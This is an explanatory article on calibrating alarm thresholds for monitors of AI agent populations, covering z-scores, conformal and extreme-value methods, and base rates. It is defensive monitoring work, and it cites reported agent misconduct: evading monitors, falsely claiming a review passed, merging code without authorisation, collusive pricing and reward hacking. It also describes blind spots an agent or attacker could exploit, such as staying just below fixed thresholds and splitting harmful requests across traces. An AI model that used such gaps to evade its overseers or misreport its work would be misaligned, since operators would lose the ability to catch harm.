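# Setting and updating alarm thresholds for monitors of changing AI agent populations

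## What a population monitor measures and what its threshold decides

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, planning a step, acting with its tools and taking in the result. A company that runs many agents cannot read everything they do, so it uses a monitor, a program that turns some part of their behaviour into a number and raises an alarm when the number passes a limit, called the alarm threshold. People usually set the threshold somewhat beyond what was normal for the agents in the past. But developers retrain agents, and companies keep adding new agents, tasks and tools, so past behaviour may not show what is normal now.

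*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a monitor, which Google had in private preview in September 2026. A lightweight statistical check of all traffic picks out unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. In one example, a user asks to see 100 items at a time, and an inventory agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent produces no error and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual enough that someone may want to review it.

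In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customer-service agents, each handling 50 customer contacts a day. The company's monitor covers the *agent population*, which consists of the agents, their tasks and their tools (an order database, a refund function, a way to pass a customer to another agent). One contact, from the customer's first message to the closing of the case, is a run, and the full record of its messages and tool calls is a trace. The monitor gives each run a *score* from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The *threshold* is 70, so a run that scores above 70 raises an alarm, and any other run passes without human review. The company chose 70 by scoring its *reference data*, a month of past runs that it presumed acceptable, though nobody had read them all. Its reviewers can properly examine about 600 alarms a day, which is their *alert budget*.

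### Runs, agents and the population

The most obvious thing to score is a single run. The trace normally contains evidence of whether the agent, for example, refunded an order that does not exist or read out another customer's address.

A monitor can also track one agent over time to catch it drifting from its usual conduct. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) does this using the activations of the agent's model, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The method averages the activations over early runs known to be benign, then measures how far each agent's activations are from that fixed average at each later step. If the distance is large enough, it flags the agent as possibly compromised. The customer-service company could more simply compare an agent's refunds per hundred contacts this week with that agent's past rate.

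Other scores describe the population and have no counterpart in a single agent, such as the share of agents that did a particular thing today, how alike their replies to similar complaints are, and how often they contact each other. Suppose that on an ordinary day 20 of the 1,000 agents waive a cancellation fee unprompted. On Tuesday, 90 do, once each. A reviewer would find little to question in any single waiver, but a jump from 2% to 9% of agents suggests a common cause, perhaps wording that customers have passed around or a flaw in the model that all the agents share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company starts many agents from one specification, a single flaw can recur identically in all of them, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently.

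Monitors often convert measures with different units to z-scores so that they can be compared. A z-score is the distance between today's value and the mean of the reference data, divided by the standard deviation of the reference data. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, raise a flag at a z-score of 2.0 for most of their measures. About 2.3% of values from a normal distribution would exceed that threshold by chance. They ran an early-stage system for auditing financial documents 220 times, with errors planted in some of the documents, and compared monitors of different scope. Monitors that looked within one run kept finding the same minor defects. Those that compared runs produced far fewer findings, but 24% of these were critical. A check on the system's structure found one integration fault, present in every run. The monitors did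 not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because the structural faults masked the errors. This was one immature system on synthetic data, but it suggests that the choice of what to score, made before any threshold is set, determines which failures a monitor can find.

### What separate limits leave out

Reid and colleagues argue that failures of interacting agents do not break down into failures of individual agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) illustrates this with a firm that has 45 customer-service agents in three teams: general support, technical support and account management. Each team has its own monitor and record of normal behaviour, with an alarm at a z-score of 2.0. One week, general support passes 13% of its contacts to the technicians, against a usual 12% (z = 1.1). The technicians send 19% of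 theirs to senior specialists, against a usual 18% (z = 1.3). The account managers are close to their usual figures, so no alarm sounds. Meanwhile, customers whose problem is half technical and half about billing are passed from general support to a technician, to an account manager, back to a technician and back to an account manager. In the illustration, this happens in 18% of the week's 45,000 contacts, and a monitor with the joint record of all three teams would put the week at z = 4.2.

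The hypothetical numbers are not quite consistent. If general support passes on 13% of contacts, at most 5,850 of the 45,000 can enter the loop, but the illustration requires 8,100. That many would have raised general support's own rate to at least 18%, more than six standard deviations above normal, and its monitor would have caught the change. The mechanism does work on a smaller scale, because a team's transfer rate counts transfers without distinguishing between customers. Twenty-five customers who each go round the full loop generate 100 transfers, and so do 100 customers transferred once each. Every team's total can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record that follows each customer across teams.

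An attacker can exploit the same blind spot. In another scenario from Nguyen and colleagues, someone makes 100 attempts across 45 agents within five minutes to talk them out of their safety rules. Each agent receives two or three attempts, about 1% of its traffic, which is below the 3% threshold for a single-agent alarm.

A population monitor can also detect small shifts that many agents share, but less reliably when the agents' scores are correlated. Suppose the weekly score of each of the 1,000 agents rises by a fifth of a standard deviation, far too little to trigger any individual alarm. If the agents vary independently, the standard deviation of their average score is smaller than that of one agent's score by a factor of about 31.6 (the square root of 1,000), so the same shift puts the population average at z = 6.3. But agents that run on one model are unlikely to vary independently.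 With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two of them, z falls to about 0.9, and the population monitor doesn't raise an alarm either.

The best measured evidence comes from *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper opens with an attacker who asks a model, in separate conversations, for a script that encrypts all files and saves the key, a web page that demands one bitcoin, and instructions for recovering encrypted files. Together these make a ransomware kit, though most such requests look like ordinary work when read separately. In the paper's tests on this kind of misuse, each harmful project consisted of six traces hidden among roughly 20 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The tests compared a monitor that scored each trace separately with the paper's own system, Meerkat, which groups similar traces and then uses a language-model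 agent to search the groups for sets that jointly break a rule.

On the biology projects at the higher dilution, the trace-by-trace monitor had an average precision near zero. (Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the harmful traces first; 1 is perfect, and random order would give about 0.01 here.) Meerkat reached 0.142 with one of the models tried, which is much better but still not good. On a hard cybersecurity case, it ranked the traces better than chance in one run out of ten at the lowest reasoning effort and in five out of ten at the highest. Its advantage was also smaller for reward hacking, where a model cheats at its task, because one trace often holds enough evidence and the simpler monitors already did fairly well. Scoring across traces therefore supplements the scoring of runs rather than replacing it. It can also be useful outside the laboratory. In 364 traces from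 the top-ranked entry on a public benchmark for agents, Meerkat found that the software around the model had been giving it the answers. When the affected results were replaced, the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth.

### False alarms, misses and the curve between them

On a given day the company's agents complete 50,000 runs. Suppose that a complete audit afterwards finds 100 of them harmful and 49,900 acceptable. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, is then 0.2%. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable cases that raise an alarm, and the *miss rate*, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that raise none. Here is how three possible thresholds would have done on that day:

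| Threshold | Acceptable runs with an alarm | Harmful runs with an alarm | Harmful runs without one | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,495 | 92 | 8 | 5% | 8% |
| 70 | 499 | 80 | 20 | 1% | 20% |
| 85 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 0.1% | 45% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the detection error trade-off curve. Engineers more often draw the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of harmful cases caught on the vertical axis instead of the share missed. Setting a threshold picks a point on the curve but doesn't change the curve itself, which improves only if the score separates harmful runs from acceptable ones more clearly.

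At a threshold of 70, the monitor raises 579 alarms, just within the alert budget, and only 80 of them are for harmful runs, because harmful runs are rare. At 60 it raises 2,587, and reviewers would have to skim or skip most of them. The company would then almost certainly miss more harmful runs than the 8% in the table, which counts only the runs the monitor fails to flag.

In practice, the miss rate is much harder to measure of the two, because nobody audits 50,000 runs a day and a harmful run that raises no alarm never reaches the reviewers' queue. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known bad outputs into the stream that human reviewers check and counting how many they catch. The same method can estimate a monitor's miss rate, at least for the kinds of failure planted.

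### From a log entry to a halt

A threshold sorts cases into two groups, and its practical effect depends on the response that the company ties to it. The mildest response is a log entry. The next mildest is to send the case to a reviewer, as the Google monitor does. Pogorelec reports that each finding goes to a triage queue with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. Boston and colleagues use four levels of severity, from negligible faults that the software handles automatically to catastrophic ones that stop automated processing. In their test, 10,210 marginal findings went to automated tracking and 243 critical ones went to people.

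Stronger responses act on the agents directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for economies in which AI agents trade with one another, modelled on the rules that pause a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Most of the triggers are population scores, such as a rapid rise in how often agents transact with each other, an abnormal share of resources going to one group of agents, or the rate at which new tools appear in the network. The lowest tier of response raises transaction costs or limits the request rate of particular fast-moving agents or of one part of the market, and the highest pauses all non-essential agent activity. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after the anomaly has been classified and, where necessary, contained.

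The proposal lists triggers but doesn't give values for them, so whoever builds such a breaker has to determine the values. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by throttling bursts of transactions, so they want the trigger conditions to change over time and stay hidden from the agents.

Reid and colleagues describe a case with a narrower response, in which sellers on an online marketplace let agents set their prices. Nobody tells the agents to collude, but each learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level. The sellers' messages contain no agreement, but a monitor of price patterns across the marketplace can still detect the matching rises. An automatic breaker then suspends the agents involved.

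False alarms are less tolerable when the response is more disruptive. Suppose the customer-service company checks once a day how often its agents transfer customers to each other, with a threshold at z = 2.0. If the measure follows a normal distribution, the check will trip about eight times a year with nothing wrong. Eight needless log entries would do no harm, but each needless halt would leave up to 50,000 customers without service. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds on the same score, such as a log entry at 2, a reviewer at 3, a cap on transfers at 4 and a halt well above that. Reid and colleagues note that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, so leaving every response to a human would be risky, even though it would avoid needless halts.

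### Model changes and universe changes

The company set its threshold of 70 using data from one month. The threshold can become outdated if either the agents or their work changes from what it was that month.

A *model change* alters agents that the monitor already covers. It may be retraining, a new model version or a new harness (the software that runs the agent's loop and turns the model's output into actions). In March, say, the company moves all 1,000 agents to a newer version of their model, which writes longer replies and consults the order database twice instead of once. The customers, tasks and tools stay the same.

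A *universe change* alters which agents, tasks, tools or environments the monitor covers. In June the company adds 200 agents for business customers and gives them a tool for amending contracts, which no agent had before. Such a change can also happen without the company deciding on it. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a few other booking agents and, six months later, works in one where dozens compete for scarce slots. Both kinds of change can happen at once, as when a company replaces its agents with another supplier's and the new agents bring their own tools.

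A threshold's error rates hold only while acceptable and harmful cases keep scoring roughly as they did when the company measured those rates. A model change can shift the scores the same agents get for the same work, and a universe change can bring in cases unlike any in the reference data. Either change can raise the false positive rate, the miss rate or both, even if the threshold stays at 70.

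## Computing a threshold from past behaviour

The customer-service company calculated its threshold of 70 from a month of past runs. Such a calculation requires choosing which period to use, which runs to remove, what to count as one case, and which formula to apply, then estimating how far the real false positive rate might be from the intended one. The last step is to test the threshold on runs that weren't used to calculate it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that teams that skip this work and pick a limit that looks sensible usually don't know how many false alarms it will produce until the monitor is live. The right target rate depends on how serious false alarms and misses are, but this section assumes a target of 1% for now.

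### Choosing and cleaning the reference data

The reference period should contain the kinds of work that the monitor will cover, including weekend work, the end-of-month billing rush and unusual requests. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of metrics for each agent, such as how often it picks each tool and how often it escalates a task.

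Whether that is enough depends on how often the company computes the score. Four weeks gives it 1.4 million run scores, but a score computed once a day for the whole population, such as the share of agents that waived a fee, gives only 28 values. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 28, the company should expect a false alarm about one day in 29. A longer period gives more values, but the agents are also more likely to have changed during it, in which case the older values describe agents that no longer exist.

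*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that financial firms use a set of an agent's reasoning traces as reference data only if it meets four conditions. The prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and known attacks. The traces must not vary too widely. The set must contain at least 500 traces for the riskiest agents (200 and 50 for the two lower tiers), and people must have marked at least 10% of them as acceptable reasoning. Only the human review could catch misbehaviour directly, and it would probably miss rare misbehaviour. At the company's base rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 50 of 500 traces would include a harmful one less than one time in ten.

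So some harmful runs will probably remain in the reference data, and they usually push the threshold up. Suppose the company wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of all the month's runs, or 50 a day, score above it. A threshold of 85 would give a false positive rate of 0.1%. But 105 runs a day score above 85, because 55 harmful runs do as well as 50 acceptable ones. The company would therefore set its threshold above 85 and miss more than the 45% of harmful runs that score 85 or less.

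Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on six sets of images, using photographs from one collection as the normal cases and images from other collections as the outliers. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. When outliers made up 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference data, the actual rates were 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. With clean reference data, the same detector would have caught 17%, 55% and 96% more outliers, respectively.

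Deleting the highest-scoring cases without looking at them lowers the threshold too far, because some of them are legitimate. In the same tests, this raised the false positive rate to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases and deleting only the real outliers worked much better. The false positive rate stayed at or just below 1%, and at 3% contamination the detector caught 52% more outliers than with the uncleaned data, close to the maximum possible gain of 55%. For the customer-service company, reviewing the month's 3,150 runs that scored above 85 would take about five days at 600 a day and would remove about 1,650 harmful runs.

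This kind of cleaning relies on harmful runs scoring high. Bashari and colleagues show that if harmful runs in the reference data score lower than acceptable ones, the error reverses, making the threshold too low and increasing false alarms. Common misbehaviour is a harder problem. Boston and colleagues found an integration fault that was present in every run, so any reference data from that system would have included it as normal behaviour.

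### Choosing what counts as one case

A monitor often scores smaller units of behaviour than the ones it raises alarms on. Suppose each of the company's runs contains ten tool calls, and the monitor scores every call and raises an alarm on the run if any score exceeds the threshold. If the company sets the threshold so that 1% of acceptable calls exceed it, and the scores vary independently, the monitor will raise an alarm on 9.6% of acceptable runs, or nearly 4,800 false alarms a day instead of 499.

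Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a general rule for units that contain several opportunities for a false positive, such as a run of several calls. If each of n independent opportunities has a false positive rate of p, the rate for the whole unit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 5% becomes 40.1% over ten opportunities and 64.2% over twenty. If the scores within a unit always rise and fall together, the rate can stay as low as p. A company therefore can't work out the rate per run from the rate per call alone, however many calls it collects.

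The remedy is to first choose the unit that reviewers will examine after an alarm (a run, a customer, an agent's day) and then reduce each such unit in the reference data to one number. Gao takes the highest score among the safe attempts at each task and computes the threshold from these maxima. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking agents' work step by step, does the same with the highest value across the steps of each trajectory. This greatly reduces the amount of reference data. In one of Gao's four tests, on agents that operate a web browser, only 23 independent task templates with safe behaviour were available for calibration. Even a threshold for a 10% false positive rate would have needed 29, so the procedure did not set one.

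The clearest measurement of the effect of using the wrong unit comes from a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested the monitor on simulated records of jet engines. A model repeatedly predicts an engine's remaining life from a window of recent sensor readings. Remaining life cannot rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the monitor compares each new prediction with the last few it accepted for the same engine. If the new prediction is too far from those, the monitor passes the decision to a person. The target was to pass on decisions for at most 5% of clean windows.

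The first thresholds came from the top 5% of window scores on ten engines, with each window treated as a separate case. On the 100 test engines, the version of the monitor that looked back at five predictions escalated 14.0% of clean windows. For one engine in ten, it escalated about a third or more of them. This is partly because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also affects its own later scores. After it rejects a prediction, it keeps comparing new ones with the old history, so one false alarm can lead to a series of them.

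They then calibrated on each engine's full record, or trajectory. They ran the monitor over every clean record as it would run in use, with the thresholds multiplied by various factors, and measured the share of each engine's windows that the monitor escalated. They chose the smallest factor that kept the average share at or below 5% after adding one imaginary engine with every window escalated. This factor was about 1.4, and it reduced the share of clean windows escalated from 14.0% to 3.4% on engines not used to choose it. With a history of 30 predictions, the original thresholds already met the target at 2.7%, and the procedure left them unchanged.

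In a simulated fleet that ran until every machine failed, the higher thresholds from calibrating on whole trajectories cut false escalations from 9.8% to 3.3%, but raised the share of healthy windows in which a stealthy attacker could force needless maintenance from 7.6% to 12.3%. The procedure needs at least 19 trajectories for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With the 50 available, a 1% target produced a monitor that never raised an alarm. Because the 5% is an average over engines, an individual engine can still have a far higher rate.

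### Four ways to compute the number

The oldest rule sets the threshold at the **mean plus k standard deviations**. *FourStat* (2026) traces it to Walter Shewhart's work on quality control around 1930. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's response time over 30 days has a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. With k = 3, the monitor raises an alarm when a reading deviates from the mean by more than 45 milliseconds, as a reading of 280 does.

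The rule needs little data, but k corresponds to a known false positive rate only if the shape of the distribution is known. For a normal distribution, 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. For an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, the figure is 1.8%. On the company's 49,900 acceptable runs a day, these rates would produce about 67 and about 900 false alarms respectively. A few extreme values in the reference data can also inflate the standard deviation and make the threshold too high to trigger alarms. The rule is easiest to justify for averages over many roughly independent runs, because the distribution of such averages tends towards the normal.

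The three-sigma limit also fails when a monitor combines many measures into one distance from normal. In d dimensions, a normal point typically lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. With nine measures, the typical normal case is at the limit, and with 36 nearly every normal case is beyond it. On two datasets with 36 and 64 measures, *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) found that a drift monitor with the fixed limit distinguished changed from unchanged data no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.50. Widening the limit to suit the number of dimensions raised the area to 1.00 and 0.89.

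To set a threshold from an **empirical quantile**, the company sorts its reference scores and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The agent failure detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses this method, with a threshold that 10% of trusted, benign traffic exceeds. The reference data give little information about rates that correspond to less than one case. With 200 scores, for example, the company can hardly tell where the top 0.1% begins.

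Tied scores are a less obvious problem, because they can make a target false alarm rate unreachable. If a language model grades runs from 1 to 10 and gives 4% of acceptable runs a 10, no threshold can produce a rate of 1%. The monitor can raise an alarm at every 10, which gives a rate of 4%, or never. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns of an agent's failure while the agent is still working. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, 25 of 48 trained versions of the monitor raised no alarm on any test case, because successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that the threshold had to go above it. In an earlier calculation, numerical rounding had let tied scores exceed the threshold, which inflated the false alarm rate for several versions.

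**A conformal quantile.** Conformal methods use almost the same number, but the justification is based on ranks. Suppose the company has 1,000 clean reference scores and scores one new clean run. If the 1,001 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore exceeds the highest reference score with probability 1/1,001, and the tenth highest with probability 10/1,001, or just under 1%. In general, for n reference scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the rth highest reference score, where r is α(n + 1) rounded down.

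With 1,000 scores, the conformal threshold is practically the same as the empirical quantile, but with 50 the two differ. The new score exceeds the highest of 50 with probability 1/51, about 2%, so no observed score can serve as a 1% threshold, and the conformal rule sets none. Ordinary software would still compute a 99% quantile by interpolating between the top two scores.

The rank argument works for any score function and any continuous distribution, and ties can only lower the false positive rate. It requires exchangeability, which independent runs from an unchanged process satisfy. Exchangeability fails if scores trend upward over the month, if the agents have changed since, or if someone trained the score function on the same runs, which would then look more normal than new ones. The guarantee also covers only one score at a time. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the rank argument to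 monitor fine-tuned models along many directions in their internal activations, with an alarm above the highest or below the lowest past value in each. With 1,000 reference runs and 50 directions, the combined false positive rate could be as high as 10%.

**A fitted tail.** To set a threshold for events rarer than any in the reference data, one has to extrapolate. Extreme value theory provides a reason to think that this can work. As *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explains, a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that the amounts by which values exceed a high level tend to follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, for most common distributions. The peaks-over-threshold method fits that curve to the highest scores. (A related method, block maxima, fits a curve to the highest score in each block of time.)

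*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) gives workable settings. Choose a preliminary level u that 2% of the scores exceed. Subtract u from each score above it, and check that there are at least 30 of these excesses, which takes about 1,500 reference scores. Then fit the scale σ and the shape ξ of the curve. If p is the share of scores above u and α the target rate, the threshold is

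u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1).

Suppose the company had only 1,500 runs and found u = 66, σ = 5 and ξ = 0.15. For a target of 0.1%, the formula gives a threshold of 85. However, with 30 excesses the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so the data could support quite different thresholds nearly as well. With σ still at 5, ξ = −0.15 would give a threshold of 78, and ξ = 0.45 would give 98.

Asadi checked fitted tails against held-out data on seven public datasets. For a target of 1%, the false positive rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% on the five datasets with at most 16 measures, but 1.8% with 36 measures and 4.1% with 64. For a target of 0.1%, it ranged from 0.01% to 1.2%. Asadi attributes the failures to the underlying model of normal behaviour, which becomes inaccurate in high dimensions. Setting the thresholds from scores on that model's own training data probably also contributed. The tests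 did not cover rates too small to observe in the reference data, where extrapolation would be most useful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how risks grow as more people use a model. It depends on similar conditions, since the fitted curve must suit the real tail and the test queries must resemble those that users will send.

### How many clean scores are enough

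A threshold set at the highest of n clean scores has an expected false positive rate of 1/(n + 1), by the rank argument. Five runs therefore can't support a rate below 16.7%, no matter how low their scores are or how far above them the next run scores. With 1,000 runs, the figure is about 0.1%.

These are averages over all the reference sets the company might have drawn, but it has only one. That set may come from an unusually quiet month, with a maximum too low for ordinary use. If a share p of all clean runs exceed a given score, the chance that n independent clean runs all fall below it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound the risk, the company can set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the share of clean runs that exceed the maximum. The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 runs, three times the expected rate, and 45% for five runs.

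The same reasoning applies to lower-ranked scores. The tenth highest of 1,000 gives a false positive rate of 1% on average, but the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine reference sets out of ten. For the company, that range is 270 to 780 false alarms a day, against an alert budget of 600. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) distinguishes a rate that holds on average from one that holds with a chosen probability, and uses the beta distribution to correct the threshold. Gao uses the same distribution, and *E-valuator* sets its threshold with a closely related binomial bound. To be 95% confident of staying under 1%, the company should use the fifth highest of its 1,000 scores instead of the tenth, and accept more misses.

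The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also gives a bound, but a much looser one. If a share q of m independent clean scores lie above the threshold, the true rate is at most q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so the bound for a threshold at the maximum, where q = 0, is 4.3% instead of 0.3%. The inequality covers every possible threshold at once, so it still holds if someone chooses the threshold after looking at the data. But it uses the same margin for every threshold, and that margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share varies much more from sample to sample than it does in the tail.

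This table gives the smallest number of clean scores that would justify a threshold at their maximum, by each standard:

| Target false positive rate | To meet it on average | To meet it with 95% confidence | With 95% confidence by Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

Bashari and colleagues ran into the first of these limits when, instead of cleaning a large reference set, they labelled 50 random cases and used only the confirmed normal ones. At a target of 1%, this method detected nothing, because 50 cases are too few to justify any alarm. A large reference set with some contamination did better.

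The confidence bounds require independent scores, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. The company's 1.5 million monthly runs come from 1,000 agents that share one model, and a price change or a website failure affects thousands of runs on the same day. The runs therefore carry less information than 1.5 million independent runs would. A cautious company could treat each day as a unit and check how much the false positive rate varies from day to day.

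### Scores that compare two groups of runs

When a score summarises many runs, its reference distribution has to be calculated in the same way as the score the monitor computes in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj show what happens otherwise. Their monitor turns each of an agent's reasoning traces into a vector, averages the vectors of the reference traces, and measures how far the average of the agent's latest 100 traces lies from this baseline. Setting a threshold requires an estimate of how large this distance gets by chance when nothing has changed.

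One common method sets the threshold by repeatedly splitting the reference traces at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. However, the halves differ in size from the samples the monitor compares in use. The typical chance distance grows with 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of traces in the two averages. The riskiest agents had 500 reference traces, so each half had 250 and the sum was 0.008. In use, the monitor compares 500 traces with 100, so the sum is 0.012. The threshold was therefore too low, and a test meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents flagged about 90%.

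For the lowest-risk agents, which had only 50 reference traces, the error went the other way. Comparing two halves of 25 traces gives 0.08, whereas comparing 50 traces with 100 gives 0.03. One agent's threshold came out at 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052. That agent had drifted, and its score should have triggered immediate quarantine, but with the inflated threshold it triggered only a request for human review.

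The correction is to draw samples of the right sizes, with replacement, from the reference traces and compute the distance between their averages. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the quantile of these distances that matches the target rate. With thresholds set this way, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and quarantined all seven drifted ones. However, the agents were simulated, with random vectors as "traces" instead of language model output, and the simulated drift was large. The perfect separation is therefore weak evidence about real agents, although the arithmetic behind the two errors would apply equally to them.

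### A single threshold against more complex methods

A fixed threshold on the highest score leaves out much of what happens during a run, such as a slow accumulation of mildly suspicious steps. Sequential tests can use this information. *E-valuator* estimates how scores are distributed at each step for successful and failed work, then combines the evidence as the steps arrive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold, using the same scores and calibration data for all methods. The comparison covered step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and a set of harmful and harmless single replies.

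The simple threshold performed well. Every method kept to its false alarm limits except one version of E-valuator, which exceeded its limit on solutions written by one of the two models. That version also caught the most wrong solutions at low target rates. The other version of E-valuator caught more harmful conversations than any other method on the provocation attempts, and the simple threshold caught the most on the single replies. The simple threshold also gave earlier warning throughout. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, well before the sequential tests did.

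The quality of the score mattered more than the method built on it. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while scores based on the writing model's own confidence in its words caught about half. A company with limited time therefore has reason to improve the score before replacing the threshold with something more elaborate. However, the tests covered text from a single model, not agents with tools. Such agents can run for much longer, and their scores may depend more on how far the work has progressed. Schirmer and colleagues note that a single threshold cannot account for this dependence.

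### Checking the threshold on held-out runs

The company should set aside part of its data before computing the threshold, then test the threshold on that part. All steps from one run, and all attempts at one task, should stay on the same side of the split. The most recent runs are the best choice for the test, rather than a random sample of old ones, because the monitor will be used on later runs. If the held-out data contain 50,000 acceptable, independent runs and the target false-alarm rate is 1%, about 500 should raise an alarm, and chance alone will rarely move the count by more than 45. Reviewers should read a sample of these alarms, since some may be real misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

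A false-alarm rate on held-out runs that is far higher than sampling error would explain suggests that those runs differ from the reference data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), thresholds that raised no alarm on 192 calibration cases flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's on new kinds of legitimate task. Sampling error would rarely account for more than about 1.6%. One of Gao's thresholds had a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7%. Gao estimates that a gap that large would have a probability of less than 0.2% if the two sets of tasks were alike.

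Gao fixed every threshold before opening the test data and used those data only once. A company that instead adjusts its threshold until the held-out runs look right has turned those runs into reference data, and it needs new held-out runs for an unbiased check.

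## Weighing false alarms against missed incidents

A held-out test can confirm that a threshold has a false positive rate of 1%, but whether 1% is the right target depends on how rare harmful runs are, how many alarms reviewers can read and how much harm a missed incident would do. With enough runs, even a rate that sounds very low can produce so many false alarms that reviewers overlook the real ones.

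### How rarity swamps an accurate monitor

Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 9 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At a higher threshold, the same monitor might detect 70% with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would then raise 7 true alarms a day and about 100 false ones, so about one in 15 would be real.

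In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate (1 minus the miss rate) and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When harm is rare, the odds that an alarm is real are close to b × d/f, where b is the share of runs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% improves those odds by only a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth improves them tenfold. If about one run in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 90% of them, an operator who wants half of all alarms to be real would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or one acceptable run in 110,000.

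The argument comes from research on detecting break-ins to computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusive record, and 58% would be real if it caught 70% of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does.

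The base rate depends heavily on what the operator counts as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. If 2% of the operator's million runs were harmful, the monitor with 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate would raise about 18,000 true alarms and 980 false ones. Nearly all the alarms would be real, but there would still be far too many for the reviewers to read. An operator that wants to find rare disasters therefore shouldn't judge its monitor by how well it detects common misconduct.

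### Costs, an alert budget or a minimum detection rate

Here are four thresholds that the operator could choose for its monitor, with the alarms that each would produce in a day:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful runs with an alarm | Acceptable runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 1% | 9.8 | 10,000 |
| 65 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 |
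| 95 | 40% | 0.001% | 4 | 10 |

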